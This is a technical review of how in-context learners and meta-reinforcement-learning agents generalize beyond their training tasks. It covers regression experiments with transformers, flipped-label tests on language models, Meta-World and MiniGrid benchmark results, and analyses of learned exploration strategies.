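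On functions that used about four inputs, the mixed network's predictions fell between those of the two specialists. A Bayesian mixture can also do this when the evidence is divided. To test whether a network could combine families that have little in common, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained one on straight lines and cosine waves, then gave it examples from weighted sums of a line and a wave. When one part dominated, the network made reasonable predictions from that family. When both parts mattered, its predictions were erratic and bore little relation to the examples. A network trained only on lines predicted roughly the line of best fit. The closest-task theorem therefore describes the network trained only on lines better than the one trained on both families.

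They also varied the frequency of the waves. Training frequencies averaged 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training sequences had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The networks handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones. The prior includes these extreme waves, so an ideal Bayesian predictor would identify them given enough examples. The networks had probably seen too few of them in training to learn to do this.

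### Fitting the best function from the trained family

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, found more orderly behaviour. They trained one transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs, one on quadratic functions (square each input, then take a weighted sum) and one on two-layer ReLU networks, and tested each on all three families. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit an ordinary model from the training family to the same examples. As the number of examples grew, the transformer's error on an unfamiliar family approached that of the fitted model. A transformer trained on linear functions therefore behaved like linear regression, whichever family the examples came from. With normally distributed noise, the function with the smallest squared error is also the closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the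 result agrees with the theorem.

The best fit from the trained family can be useless. For a quadratic function $y=\sum_i w_i x_i^2$ with normally distributed inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[x_j\,y]=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_j x_i^2]=0$$

The quadratic function's output is uncorrelated with every input, so the best linear fit always predicts zero. If the transformer follows linear regression here, its predictions get closer to zero as the context grows. It ends up with the same error as a learner that ignores the examples, even though 20 examples are enough to determine the function exactly.

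The clearest sign that the transformers are doing regression is a spike in error at exactly 20 examples. A linear fit with 20 weights has to pass through all 20 points. On quadratic data this takes extreme weights, which give very bad predictions on other inputs. The transformers trained on linear and on quadratic functions both showed this spike on unfamiliar families. Training on up to a million different linear functions did not help with the other families. The evidence is still indirect, because two procedures can have similar average errors without making the same predictions.

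Wang and colleagues then trained one transformer on all three families and tested it on four new ones: square-root functions, cubic functions, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) units. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three single-family transformers. They call this a "low-test-error preference", meaning the learner uses whichever trained family predicts the current task best. However, the transformer trained only on ReLU networks was the best of the three on all four new families, so a learner that fell back on ReLU networks whenever the data looked unfamiliar would have produced the same results.

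A calculation with simpler tasks removes this ambiguity. Every training task is now a linear function of three inputs, and the tasks form groups, each with its own typical weights and typical inputs. For an ideal predictor, the relative weight of two groups $\alpha$ and $\beta$ after seeing the context is

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,\exp(\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w)$$

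where $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the groups' shares of the training data, $\Psi_w$ compares how well the groups explain the outputs, and $\Psi_\mu$ compares how close their typical inputs are to those in the context. When four groups had the same inputs and the test function was a ReLU network, groups with lower error got more weight. When the groups had nearly equal errors but their typical inputs lay between 1.7 and 15.6 units from the test inputs, the nearest group got the most weight. A learner may therefore settle on a task partly because the inputs look familiar, even if that task explains the outputs no better than another.

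These results come from the exact formula for an ideal predictor, so they don't show that a trained transformer weighs tasks this way. Wang and colleagues' proof that a group with lower error gains weight assumes that the matrix $x_ix_i^\top$ has no eigenvalue below 1 for any example. When $x_i$ has more than one component, this matrix always has a zero eigenvalue, so the proof doesn't apply to these experiments.

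### What a prompt can reach when the weights are frozen

A prompt gives a frozen network more data to update its belief state, so Bayesian theory also implies limits on what prompting can achieve. Genewein and colleagues tested this in their work on prompt tuning, using networks trained on coins of every bias. They searched for the prefix, a short sequence placed before the flips, that best specialized a network to a given target.

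One target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Training covered this coin, so a long enough record of its flips would bring the network's prediction arbitrarily close to 20%. Six flips are too few, since no heads gives a prediction of 12.5% and one head gives 25%, so none of the 64 possible six-flip prefixes was optimal. The researchers did succeed with a "soft" prefix, made of six vectors of real numbers that they tuned by gradient descent and that correspond to no actual flips.

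The other target was a mixture in which each sequence came from a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chance. Both coins were in the training distribution, but only retraining the weights produced optimal predictions. No prefix did, not even a soft prefix of 25 vectors. After $n$ flips with $h$ heads, the ideal predictor's posterior over the bias $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$, which has at most one peak. More flips can move or sharpen that peak, but they can't produce the two peaks this mixture needs. So a prompt could select a trained task but not give the network a new prior over trained tasks like this one.

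Genewein and colleagues argue, without testing it, that a prompt may also fail to reach a substantially novel task. The more training covered, the fewer tasks this rules out. In theory, a predictor whose prior includes every computable process can be prompted to imitate any of them, though the prompt may have to be very long. The theory only partly applies to soft prefixes, because they can put a network into states that no sequence of coin flips would produce. One soft prefix made even an untrained transformer predict random coins almost optimally for 50 flips.

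### Whether regression represents language models

In all these experiments the researchers knew exactly what the training distribution contained, whereas a language model's task prior is implicit. Yadlowsky and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as a family of tasks, or as a combination of two families, in natural language. They tried to train a version of their model that takes numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but could not reduce its training loss much. Garg and colleagues leave open how far large language models learn the way their transformers did.

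Models trained on text may behave differently from those trained on regression tasks. A network trained only on linear functions gains nothing from learning any procedure beyond fitting them. Text contains worked calculations, ciphers and the rules of invented games, so predicting it may reward more general procedures. The regression results show that a transformer can fail to learn what its training doesn't reward, but they don't show that transformers in general can't learn it.

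Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on random words sorted into ten classes. They assigned the classes by applying a random linear rule to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Llama was right about 10% of the time, which is chance. It did far better when it only had to find an earlier occurrence of the same word and repeat its label. A small transformer trained on a reduced version of the sorting task could do it, so the task is learnable. But the rule doesn't depend on what the words mean and uses only 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent each one, so Llama's failure to find it is weak evidence about how it would handle new tasks that a person might set.

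Another of their tests is closer to ordinary use. The model had to answer a simple question, such as naming a word's opposite, and spell the answer backwards. If the word is "hot", the right output is "dloc". Llama more often reversed the given word, which would give "toh". Wang and colleagues argue that reversing a given word is the more common task in text, so the model seems to have applied a familiar task that only partly fits the examples. When several familiar tasks were possible, examples helped the model apply the right one. In one test, a language model was given sentences that it could sort by sentiment, subject or location, with meaningless strings as labels. As the examples accumulated, it sorted by the right criterion far more accurately than by the other two.

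### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Flipping the labels makes the examples contradict something the model already knows. For instance, the prompt might show positive film reviews labelled negative and negative ones labelled positive, followed by a new review. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on six datasets with 16 examples per label. They scored answers against the original labels, so accuracy below 50% means the model followed the flip. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%; following the flip completely would have taken it to 9.7%. The GPT-3 models fell no further than chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, which had extra training on instructions, never fell clearly below chance.

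A Bayesian learner can fall to chance accuracy while learning that labels are flipped, so accuracy at chance isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. Suppose a model classifies reviews correctly 90% of the time, and its prior gives a 1% chance that the labels are random and a one-in-a-million chance that they are flipped. After about four flipped examples, it would typically find random labels the most likely explanation and start guessing. After about 25, it would find flipped labels more likely and reverse its answers. A test with few examples therefore can't show whether a model at chance needs more examples or gives flipped labels no probability at all.

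Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, gave LLaMA and Falcon models as many in-context examples as they could use. The models usually still did significantly worse at predicting flipped labels than ordinary ones.

Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded, in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, that small models cannot flip their labels. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the flipped labels on 51.6% of reviews in one film dataset and 52.6% in another. These rates are about chance and support a weaker conclusion than Krishna Kumar's. Accuracy on the original labels fell by 5 to 10 points with one example and by more than 40 with eight, so further examples might have taken it below chance. Each prompt also included an instruction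 to classify the review's sentiment, which contradicted the examples. The headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is not evidence, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, a 2025 comparison of architectures, reports the opposite result for models just as small. Even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters got better at giving flipped answers as the number of flipped examples grew, so small size alone can't explain Krishna Kumar's result. Models built mainly on attention, the mechanism that lets transformers use earlier input, improved the most.

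Even if a model reversed all its sentiment labels to match the examples, that wouldn't prove it had learned a new task. It can already judge sentiment, and it has had plenty of practice swapping one word for another in its training text, so it may only need to combine the two skills. Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer, however, failed to combine a line and a wave.

Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" remove the conflict with prior knowledge, but the model still has to learn which label goes with which sentiment. Wei and colleagues found that large models lost little accuracy with such labels and small ones lost more. Jane Pan, also in 2023, called this ability "task learning". Wang and colleagues dispute the name because a model can do it by copying the label of a similar example. They trained transformers to classify inputs with a linear function and take the label from the context.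 The transformer trained on the widest range of labels also handled labels it had never seen. When the classification rule became quadratic, that variety no longer helped and the transformers failed, even if the right label appeared among the examples.

In the newest tests, language models override prior knowledge more readily, though often by using skills they already have. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models answered questions about images that contradict world knowledge. Without examples, the models gave near-zero probability to many correct counts, but sixteen examples raised this probability substantially. The models could presumably already count, so the examples may mainly have led them to rely on the image rather than on prior knowledge.

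*CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn new knowledge from 500 supplied contexts and apply it, which takes more than a change of strategy. GPT-5.1, the best model in the February 2026 tests, solved 23.7% of the tasks, though newer models may do better. A low score could come from a restrictive task prior or from overlooking a detail in the context.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) separates learning a new structure from using it. The models had to infer a hidden layout from the context, such as positions along a line, and then use it in a second task. They could work out the second task's rule from examples when they already knew the layout, but they could make little use of a layout they had inferred from the context. Frontier models did better than open-weight ones, especially when the layout was a line. Some failures on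 new tasks may therefore occur because the model has represented the new structure but can't apply it.

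## How well do meta-reinforcement-learning agents do on held-out and extrapolated tasks?

Researchers usually report how meta-reinforcement-learning agents score on "unseen" tasks, but these tasks vary widely in how far they are from training. An unseen task may involve a familiar drawer in a new position, a room larger than any in training, or a kind of job the agent has never practised. Scores tend to fall as tasks get further from training. But some of the best-known low scores occurred because the agent had not properly learned its training tasks either.

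### New instances of trained tasks

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, built 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing a puck or opening a window. Their easiest test for meta-learners, ML1, uses only one kind of task. The agent trains on 50 random arrangements of the object and the goal, then faces 50 new ones. It can't observe the goal's position, so it has to find it by trial and error. RL² generalized best of the three meta-learners they tested on ML1, although the researchers still saw room for improvement.

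Transformers can come close to the maximum score at this distance. In-context reinforcement learning gives a transformer a record of its own actions and rewards as context. Much of this work builds on Algorithm Distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues presented in 2023. They recorded an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm as it learned many separate tasks, and trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the record. On a new task, the transformer should improve from episode to episode, as the algorithm did.

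Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested this method on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees a 7 × 7 patch of its surroundings. For each of six task types, they trained a model on 400 tasks and tested it on 20 new ones of the same type. Algorithm Distillation's average return per episode was between 0.87 and 0.94 on all six types (the maximum is 1).

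An agent can also fail on held-out tasks from its training distribution if that distribution is too hard to learn. Alchemy, a chemistry-themed benchmark that Jane Wang and colleagues released in 2021, changes its hidden rules each episode, and the agent has to discover them by experiment. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, cite Alchemy as a case where memory-based agents fail. When such an agent wasn't told during training which task it was facing, it did about as well as a random policy. Alchemy's test episodes come from the same generator as its training episodes, so the low score isn't evidence about tasks outside the training distribution.

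### When a parameter leaves its trained range

Zhang and colleagues also trained single models on all six MiniGrid task types together and tested them on four other types. One of the four is a larger version of a training task in which the agent has to cross a room through gaps in streams of deadly lava. The training rooms were nine squares wide with two or three streams, and the test rooms were eleven squares wide with five. Algorithm Distillation's average return was 0.64 in the test rooms, compared with 0.92 in the nine-square rooms with three streams.

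Larger rooms are harder for any agent, so novelty can't account for the whole drop. Rooms with walls instead of lava give a rough estimate of the effect of difficulty alone, because the agents were trained on both sizes of those rooms. The same increase in size and number of barriers lowered Algorithm Distillation's return by 0.06 with walls and 0.28 with lava. The drops were 0.04 and 0.11 for CV-ICRL, the researchers' own version of Algorithm Distillation, which also predicts its future reward and adds the prediction to its input. Leaving the trained range therefore seems to lower return by more than the added difficulty would.

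The comparison is imperfect because the scores for trained rooms come from separate models, each specialized in one task type. The test rooms also weren't entirely new, since the combined models had trained in rooms of the same size with the same number of barriers, but those barriers were all walls.

An RL² agent failed more completely in a 2018 experiment by Rein Houthooft and colleagues. According to Alver and Precup, the agent had learned to move a simulated ant forwards but could not move it in the opposite direction, even though only the rewarded direction had changed. If every training task rewards forward movement, the agent never needs to use the reward to work out which way to go. Meta-training then doesn't teach it to try another direction when moving forwards is no longer rewarded.

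### New kinds of task in Meta-World

Yu and colleagues designed Meta-World because they thought tests like the ant's were too narrow. An agent that has only practised running in different directions is very unlikely to learn quickly how to open a door. In their harder tests, no continuous parameter describes how the kinds of task differ. ML10 trains the agent on ten kinds of task and ML45 trains it on 45, and each then tests it on five others. The agent doesn't receive a task label, so it has to identify the task from experience.

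These test tasks are still fairly close to the training tasks. Yu and colleagues chose training tasks that were structurally similar to the test tasks, and every task uses the same arm, controls and observation format. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gives the example of an agent that learns to close a drawer in training and has to open one in the test. Yu and colleagues also varied the positions of objects within each kind of task, partly so that an agent could not just memorize that anything in a certain place is a door.

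The 2021 revision of their paper gives these success rates:

| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, held-out tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

PEARL uses the agent's experience to form a probabilistic estimate of the task, which it gives to the policy. Each figure is a maximum success rate averaged over ten training runs, so the figures probably overstate what an agent typically achieves.

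RL² scores about 51 points lower on ML10's held-out tasks than on its training tasks, which looks like a clear failure to generalize. MAML's score drops by less than one point on ML45, but only because it solves so few of the training tasks. PEARL scores higher on ML45's held-out tasks than on its training tasks, so the two sets must differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. Since there are only five held-out kinds of task, a score of 36% could come from an agent that reliably solves one or two and hardly ever solves the rest.

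Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that a second set of reward functions, V2, had overwritten the original set, V1, and that researchers had compared results across the two. In the pick-and-place task, V1 gives a reward of about 1,200 per step on success, whereas V2 gives 10. RL², which takes the raw reward as an input, scored much lower on held-out tasks with V1, probably because such large inputs made training harder. MAML's scores did not differ significantly between the two.

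RL² originally scored 50% on ML10's training tasks and 10% on its held-out tasks, far below the figures in the revision. Much of the improvement on held-out tasks may therefore come from the rewards, without any change in how the agent handles unfamiliar tasks.

More recent scores are not clearly higher. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025) reports that MAML solved 21.0% of training tasks and 13.2% of held-out ones, with held-out success levelling off while training success kept rising. McLean and colleagues describe the overall performance of MAML and RL² as modest. In their tests, MAML did about equally well whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 kinds of task.

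*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) claims that a learner called GLiBRL outperforms eight other methods. GLiBRL learns a set of features during meta-training, then models each task's rewards and dynamics as weighted sums of those features. It can therefore update its beliefs about the weights exactly by Bayes's rule, whereas earlier methods had to approximate. However, if no weighted sum of the learned features describes a new task, even exact updating can only find the closest fit.

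Wizwand's leaderboard *Meta Reinforcement Learning on MetaWorld ML45* lists GLiBRL at 45% and the next-best method at 38%, but it doesn't specify the benchmark version or whether the tasks were held out. If they were, 45% would be only about five points above MAML's figure in the 2021 revision. The two figures may not measure the same thing, though, because McLean and colleagues let an agent adapt for ten episodes before they measure success, whereas You and Kurniawati report "zero-shot" performance. Hoppmann and Scholz complain that papers in this field often illustrate their performance measures informally and rarely define them mathematically, which makes fair comparison difficult.

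### Does the memory hold a belief about the trained tasks?

Alver and Precup propose that failures like the ant's occur because the agent's recurrent memory works as a belief state over the training tasks. If the current task isn't one of them, the memory can't represent it correctly, and the agent has no good basis for choosing actions.

To test this, they trained an RL² agent on a two-armed bandit in which one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. There are only two tasks, one for each position of the paying arm, and the agent gets ten pulls. They also trained a control agent that has no memory between pulls, so it can't learn from earlier ones. After the first pull, its observation includes the identity of the current task, which is exactly the information a correct belief state would supply.

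Both agents pulled a random arm first and the rewarded arm every time after that, for an average reward of 9.5 out of 10. This is the best possible average, since the first pull is a guess and the other nine can all be right. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second. Alver and Precup conclude that the information RL² carries between episodes is a belief about which task it is in.

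The result fits this account but doesn't establish it, because any agent that plays perfectly would match the control. For example, an agent that stays with an arm after a reward and switches after no reward also averages 9.5, without any belief about tasks. A test outside the training distribution could distinguish this agent from one that holds a belief over the two trained tasks. If the rewarded arm changed halfway through, the agent with the simple rule would lose one pull and recover. The agent with the belief might not recover, because it would face evidence that is impossible under its prior. Alver and Precup trained and tested their agents on the same two tasks, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Mikulik and colleagues' comparison of networks' internal states with Bayesian ones is more direct evidence for a belief state.

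Alver and Precup also apply their account to several published failures, with mixed success. The account explains why RL² does poorly when rewards are sparse, since an agent that receives no reward gets little evidence about its task, and it also fits the ant results. It is less convincing for Meta-World, where they attribute RL²'s poor early results on ML1 to test tasks that the agent had not trained on. Those tasks differ from the training tasks only in the positions of objects and goals, and RL² was the best of the three methods on ML1 in the 2021 revision. The reward scale that hurt RL² on ML10 may also have contributed to the early ML1 results.

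Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained recurrent agents in the style of RL² on mazes and on video games with randomly generated levels, then tested them on new instances from the same families. After a few episodes on a new instance, an agent's hidden state (its memory) settled into a cycle, even though nothing reset it between episodes. The hidden state soon returned to this cycle after the researchers disturbed it or the environment. The shape of the cycle depended on the task, and similar behaviours had similar cycles.

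Li and colleagues think these cycles help agents ignore irrelevant variation and adapt when the environment changes. The same stability could be a disadvantage on an unfamiliar task, because an agent that has settled into a cycle suited to a trained task may treat evidence that the task is different as a disturbance to recover from. Their tests on new mazes and levels don't address this.

### Which regularities the agent absorbs

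If agents do hold beliefs about trained tasks, how they represent those tasks matters. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, studied this with a game on a 7 × 7 board of tiles, all covered at the start except one red tile. The player uncovers tiles until all the red ones are showing, gaining a point for each red tile and losing one for each blue. In one set of boards, a simple grammar arranges the red tiles into chains, trees or loops.

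For comparison, the researchers made boards with similar statistics but no such grammar. They trained a network to predict any tile from the other 48, then used its predictions to generate new boards one tile at a time. The two sets of boards did not differ significantly in the balance of red and blue or in how often nearby tiles had the same colour.

Separate recurrent agents trained for a million episodes on either the grammar boards or the comparison boards, and each was tested on new boards from its own set. Fifty people also played, half on each set, with no training beforehand. People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the grammar boards than on the comparison boards, while the agents uncovered more. People did better than the agents on both sets.

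Some of the comparison boards happened to obey the grammar. People did better on these than on the rest, while the agents showed no significant difference. In one example, people followed a chain perfectly once they had uncovered enough of it to recognize the pattern, but agents kept uncovering blue tiles. Adding convolutional layers, which make spatial patterns easier for a network to learn, improved the agents overall but sharpened the contrast with people.

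The agents trained on grammar boards played new ones fairly well. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned statistical patterns that the rules produce, without learning the rules. The prior an agent learns therefore depends on both the training tasks and what its network learns easily.

This makes behaviour outside the training distribution hard to predict from the task generator alone. Two learners could do equally well on new 7 × 7 boards, one by using the chain rule and the other by using tile statistics, but perform very differently on a larger board with longer chains. Good scores on held-out tasks from the training distribution therefore can't be used to tell the two apart.

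### In-context reinforcement learning on new task types

Zhang and colleagues' other three MiniGrid tests go further from training than the larger lava rooms. The six training types were two sizes of room with walls, two kinds of lava room, a task that requires the agent to fetch a key and unlock a door, and a longer task in which it must also move a ball out of the way and pick up an object behind the door. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the average return:

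| Test task | What is new | Algorithm Distillation | CV-ICRL | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-6x6 | Unlock a door, then reach a green square | 90%, 0.45 | 100%, 0.76 | 0%, 0.00 |
| DoorKey-8x8 | The same in a larger room | 100%, 0.44 | 100%, 0.63 | 0%, 0.00 |
| FourRooms | Four connected rooms, with random start and goal | 75%, 0.11 | 65%, 0.19 | 25%, 0.23 |

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) adapts in a way that resembles Thompson sampling. Its scores of 0% are weak evidence about the effect of novelty, because it had already scored 0% and 5% on the two types of room with walls.

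Algorithm Distillation and CV-ICRL look better by success rate than by average return. A 75% success rate with an average return of 0.11 suggests that success means reaching the goal at some point during the test, which an agent might do by wandering. The returns are more informative. On all three tasks, both methods' returns are well below the 0.87 or more that they reached on the trained types, though CV-ICRL's 0.76 on the smaller DoorKey task is substantial for a type it had never trained on.

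DoorKey is new only as a combination. The agent had practised unlocking doors in one set of training tasks and walking to a green square in another. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests how a frozen transformer might put the two together. They model its behaviour as a mixture of the policies it learned to imitate:

$$\pi(a\mid s,C)=\sum_i P(\pi_i\mid C)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ is the current state, $C$ is the record of the agent's experience so far, and $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ are the policies that produced its training data. If this model were exactly right, the transformer could never take an action that all the training policies rule out in that state. But it could solve a new task by relying on different policies at different times, for example one that unlocks doors until the door is open, then one that heads for the green square.

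The agents may have scored low on FourRooms because they had learned to head for one corner. In the standard versions of the crossing and DoorKey tasks, the green goal square is always in the same corner, whereas FourRooms places it at random. An agent that headed for that corner would do reasonably well on DoorKey and badly on FourRooms. DPT's average return of 0.23 fits this explanation. It could come from failing completely in three quarters of the layouts and scoring about 0.92 in the rest, as an agent might if the goal happened to lie on its usual route.

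An agent can also do poorly on a familiar task if the record in its input is unlike those it was trained on. CV-ICRL's record includes its own earlier predictions of future reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these predictions with zeros, the model's average return fell from 0.94 to 0.09 in a type of room with walls that it had been trained on. Holding the predictions at their first value lowered the return to 0.29. The model had learned to act on records with meaningful predictions in them.

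Zhang and colleagues' tests in other environments used tasks closer to the training tasks. On Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, "unseen" means new levels of a game that the model has trained on. On Meta-World they used only ML1, which tests new positions within the same kind of task. CV-ICRL scored 426 for reaching a target, against 253 for Algorithm Distillation, and 55 for pushing an object, against 18. With V2 rewards, the arm earns 10 for every step at the goal, so 55 is less than it would earn from six successful steps. The original experiments took only about 512 hours on a single graphics card, so they are weak evidence about much larger agents such as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

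## Why do agents keep exploring the way their training tasks rewarded?

An agent learns its exploration strategy during meta-training, so the strategy suits the training tasks and may not suit any others. The ant that could only run forwards, for example, had never learned to search for the rewarded direction. If an agent has learned to skip certain places, it gets no evidence from them and can't find out that the reward is there in a new task.

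A small change in the tasks can cause this failure. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to find a hidden target at most 0.5 units from its starting point. The robot had two episodes per task and got a reward only when it came close to the target. They then moved the targets into rings further out, the furthest 0.65 to 0.7 units away. RL² and two later learners, VariBAD and HyperX, got worse as the targets moved outwards, even after some extra training on the new targets. HyperX gets a bonus during meta-training for visiting unfamiliar states, so a lack of exploration in training probably isn't the whole explanation. Ajay and colleagues point out that HyperX is still optimised for its training tasks and doesn't use the unfamiliar states to learn behaviour for other tasks.

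### How a learned search divides its time

Ajay and colleagues also analysed a simple model of goal search. In each episode the agent ends up at one place, which is place $g$ with probability $\pi(g)$. Once it has found the goal, it returns there in every later episode. The search takes $1/\pi(g)$ episodes on average, and the model uses this number as the agent's regret, its loss compared with an agent that knew the goal from the start. If $q(g)$ is the fraction of training tasks with the goal at $g$, meta-training minimizes

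$$\sum_g \frac{q(g)}{\pi(g)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_g\pi(g)=1$$

A small increase in $\pi(g)$ lowers this sum at a rate of $q(g)/\pi(g)^2$. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every place, because otherwise the agent could lower the sum by moving some probability from one place to another. The best search probability is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{q(g)}$.

Suppose the goal can be in any of 100 places, and in 99% of training tasks it is in one of the same ten. Each of those ten has a prior probability of 0.099, and each of the other 90 has about 0.00011. The table gives the average number of episodes each search needs.

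| How the agent searches | Goal in a usual place | Goal in an unusual place | Average over training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All places equally often | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to the prior | 10 | 9,000 | 100 |
| In proportion to the square root of the prior | 13 | 388 | 17 |
| Only the ten usual places | 10 | never finds it | infinite |

The square-root search is about six times as fast as blind search on the training tasks, but takes almost four times as long when the goal is in an unusual place. If a new set of tasks put the goal in all 100 places equally often, the square-root search would take 351 episodes on average. In the model, the agent also keeps the same search probabilities in every episode until it finds the goal.

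If the unusual places never held the goal in training, the strategy in the last row is best. An agent using it never finds a goal outside the ten usual places, however long it searches, so its regret on such a task is infinite.

The disadvantage is probably smaller than the model predicts for an agent with memory, which needn't visit the same empty place twice. If it checked the ten usual places first, it would find a goal among the other 90 after 55.5 episodes on average, barely more than the 50.5 it would need if it checked all 100 in random order. But it must have learned to keep searching after the tenth place, which it can't have done if every training goal was in the first ten.

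### When the best strategy is not to learn

Agents can also learn not to explore at all, even when exploring would increase their reward in some training tasks. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied a bandit with a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0 and a risky arm whose average reward $\mu$ is drawn for each task from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each pull of the risky arm gives $\mu$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. Tasks differ more when $\sigma_p$ is larger, and the agent needs more pulls to estimate $\mu$ when $\sigma_l$ is larger.

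In their analysis, the agent pulls the risky arm $n$ times, forms an estimate $\hat\mu$ and keeps the arm only if the estimate is positive. With a lifetime of $T$ pulls, the best amount of exploration is

$$n^*=\arg\max_n\Big[-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mu\,P(\hat\mu>0\mid\mu)\big]\Big]$$

The first term is the expected loss from exploring, since the risky arm loses 1 per pull on average. The second is the reward the agent can expect from using its estimate in the remaining pulls.

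The simplest case has no noise, so a single pull reveals $\mu$. If $\sigma_p$ is 0.5, the risky arm is better than the safe one in 2.3% of tasks, and knowing $\mu$ raises the expected reward by only 0.0042 per remaining pull. Over a lifetime of 100 pulls that comes to 0.42, less than the average loss of 1 from the trial pull. The best strategy is therefore to take the safe arm every time. In the 2.3% of tasks where the risky arm is better, this strategy loses about 19 points per lifetime.

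When rewards are noisy, a few trial pulls may reduce the agent's reward without giving it enough information to act on. Expected return can then have two peaks, one at no exploration and another at a substantial amount. As the tasks become more varied or less noisy, the second peak becomes higher than the first, and the best strategy changes abruptly. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary of this kind between learning and a hard-coded choice. With longer lifetimes, learning was the better strategy in a wider range of tasks.

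They then trained recurrent networks by the RL² method at many settings of $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. The networks' behaviour matched the theory, including how the boundary moved with the lifetime. A network trained at settings where exploring wasn't worthwhile always took the safe arm, even in tasks where the risky arm was better. Its hidden state seemed to settle into the same pattern in every task, whereas a network that had learned to explore settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better.

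An agent like this would never pull a risky arm, so it would behave the same way even if every risky arm in a new set of tasks had an average reward of 1. Better optimization in the outer loop wouldn't help, because the agent's behaviour is well adapted to its training tasks.

Close to the boundary, agents trained on the same tasks can learn different strategies. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights, at a setting where learning was still the better strategy in theory. Some networks never pulled the risky arm, while the rest explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly. An average over a few training runs can therefore describe behaviour that none of the agents shows, and Lange and Sprekeler warn against drawing conclusions from pooled networks.

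### Why a different lifetime makes a strategy wrong

In the noise-free bandit with $\sigma_p=0.5$, trying the risky arm becomes worthwhile at a lifetime of about 237 pulls. An agent trained for 100 pulls and then given 1,000 would never try it, and would lose about 3.2 points on average compared with an agent that did. An agent trained for 1,000 pulls and then given 100 would make the trial pull and lose about 0.6 points. Both losses come from the change in lifetime, not from wrong beliefs about the arms.

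Lange and Sprekeler tested this in a 6 × 6 grid world with three rewarded objects. The least valuable object was always in the same place, the second most valuable could be in any of five places, and the most valuable in any of eleven. Reaching an object sent the agent back to its starting corner, so it could collect the same reward again. Agents trained with very short lifetimes walked straight to the fixed object repeatedly. Agents trained with longer lifetimes first looked for the second most valuable object, and those trained with the longest lifetimes searched for the most valuable one.

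The agents' return per step fell as the gap between their training and test lifetimes grew. Agents trained on short lifetimes kept collecting the smallest reward even when they had 100 steps to look for something better. The agents could account for time within the lifetime they had trained on. For instance, they switched to the nearer object when too few steps remained to reach a valuable one again.

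This is a problem in robotics, where designers may want a robot to adapt within a few steps so that it doesn't damage itself. Lange and Sprekeler note that training for such a short horizon favours agents that explore too little to find the best behaviour.

### Training that discourages exploration

Agents can also fail to explore even when exploring would have earned more reward in training. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, gave agents a bandit in which the first arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other arms give 0 on average, though some give much more. With 100 pulls, the best strategy is to look for one of these better arms and then keep pulling it.

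An untrained agent can't yet return reliably to a good arm after finding one. Trying an unfamiliar arm therefore lowers its reward by 0.5 on average and brings little later benefit, so the outer loop makes such trials rarer. Once the agent has stopped exploring, it finds no good arms to practise returning to, and further training doesn't restore exploration.

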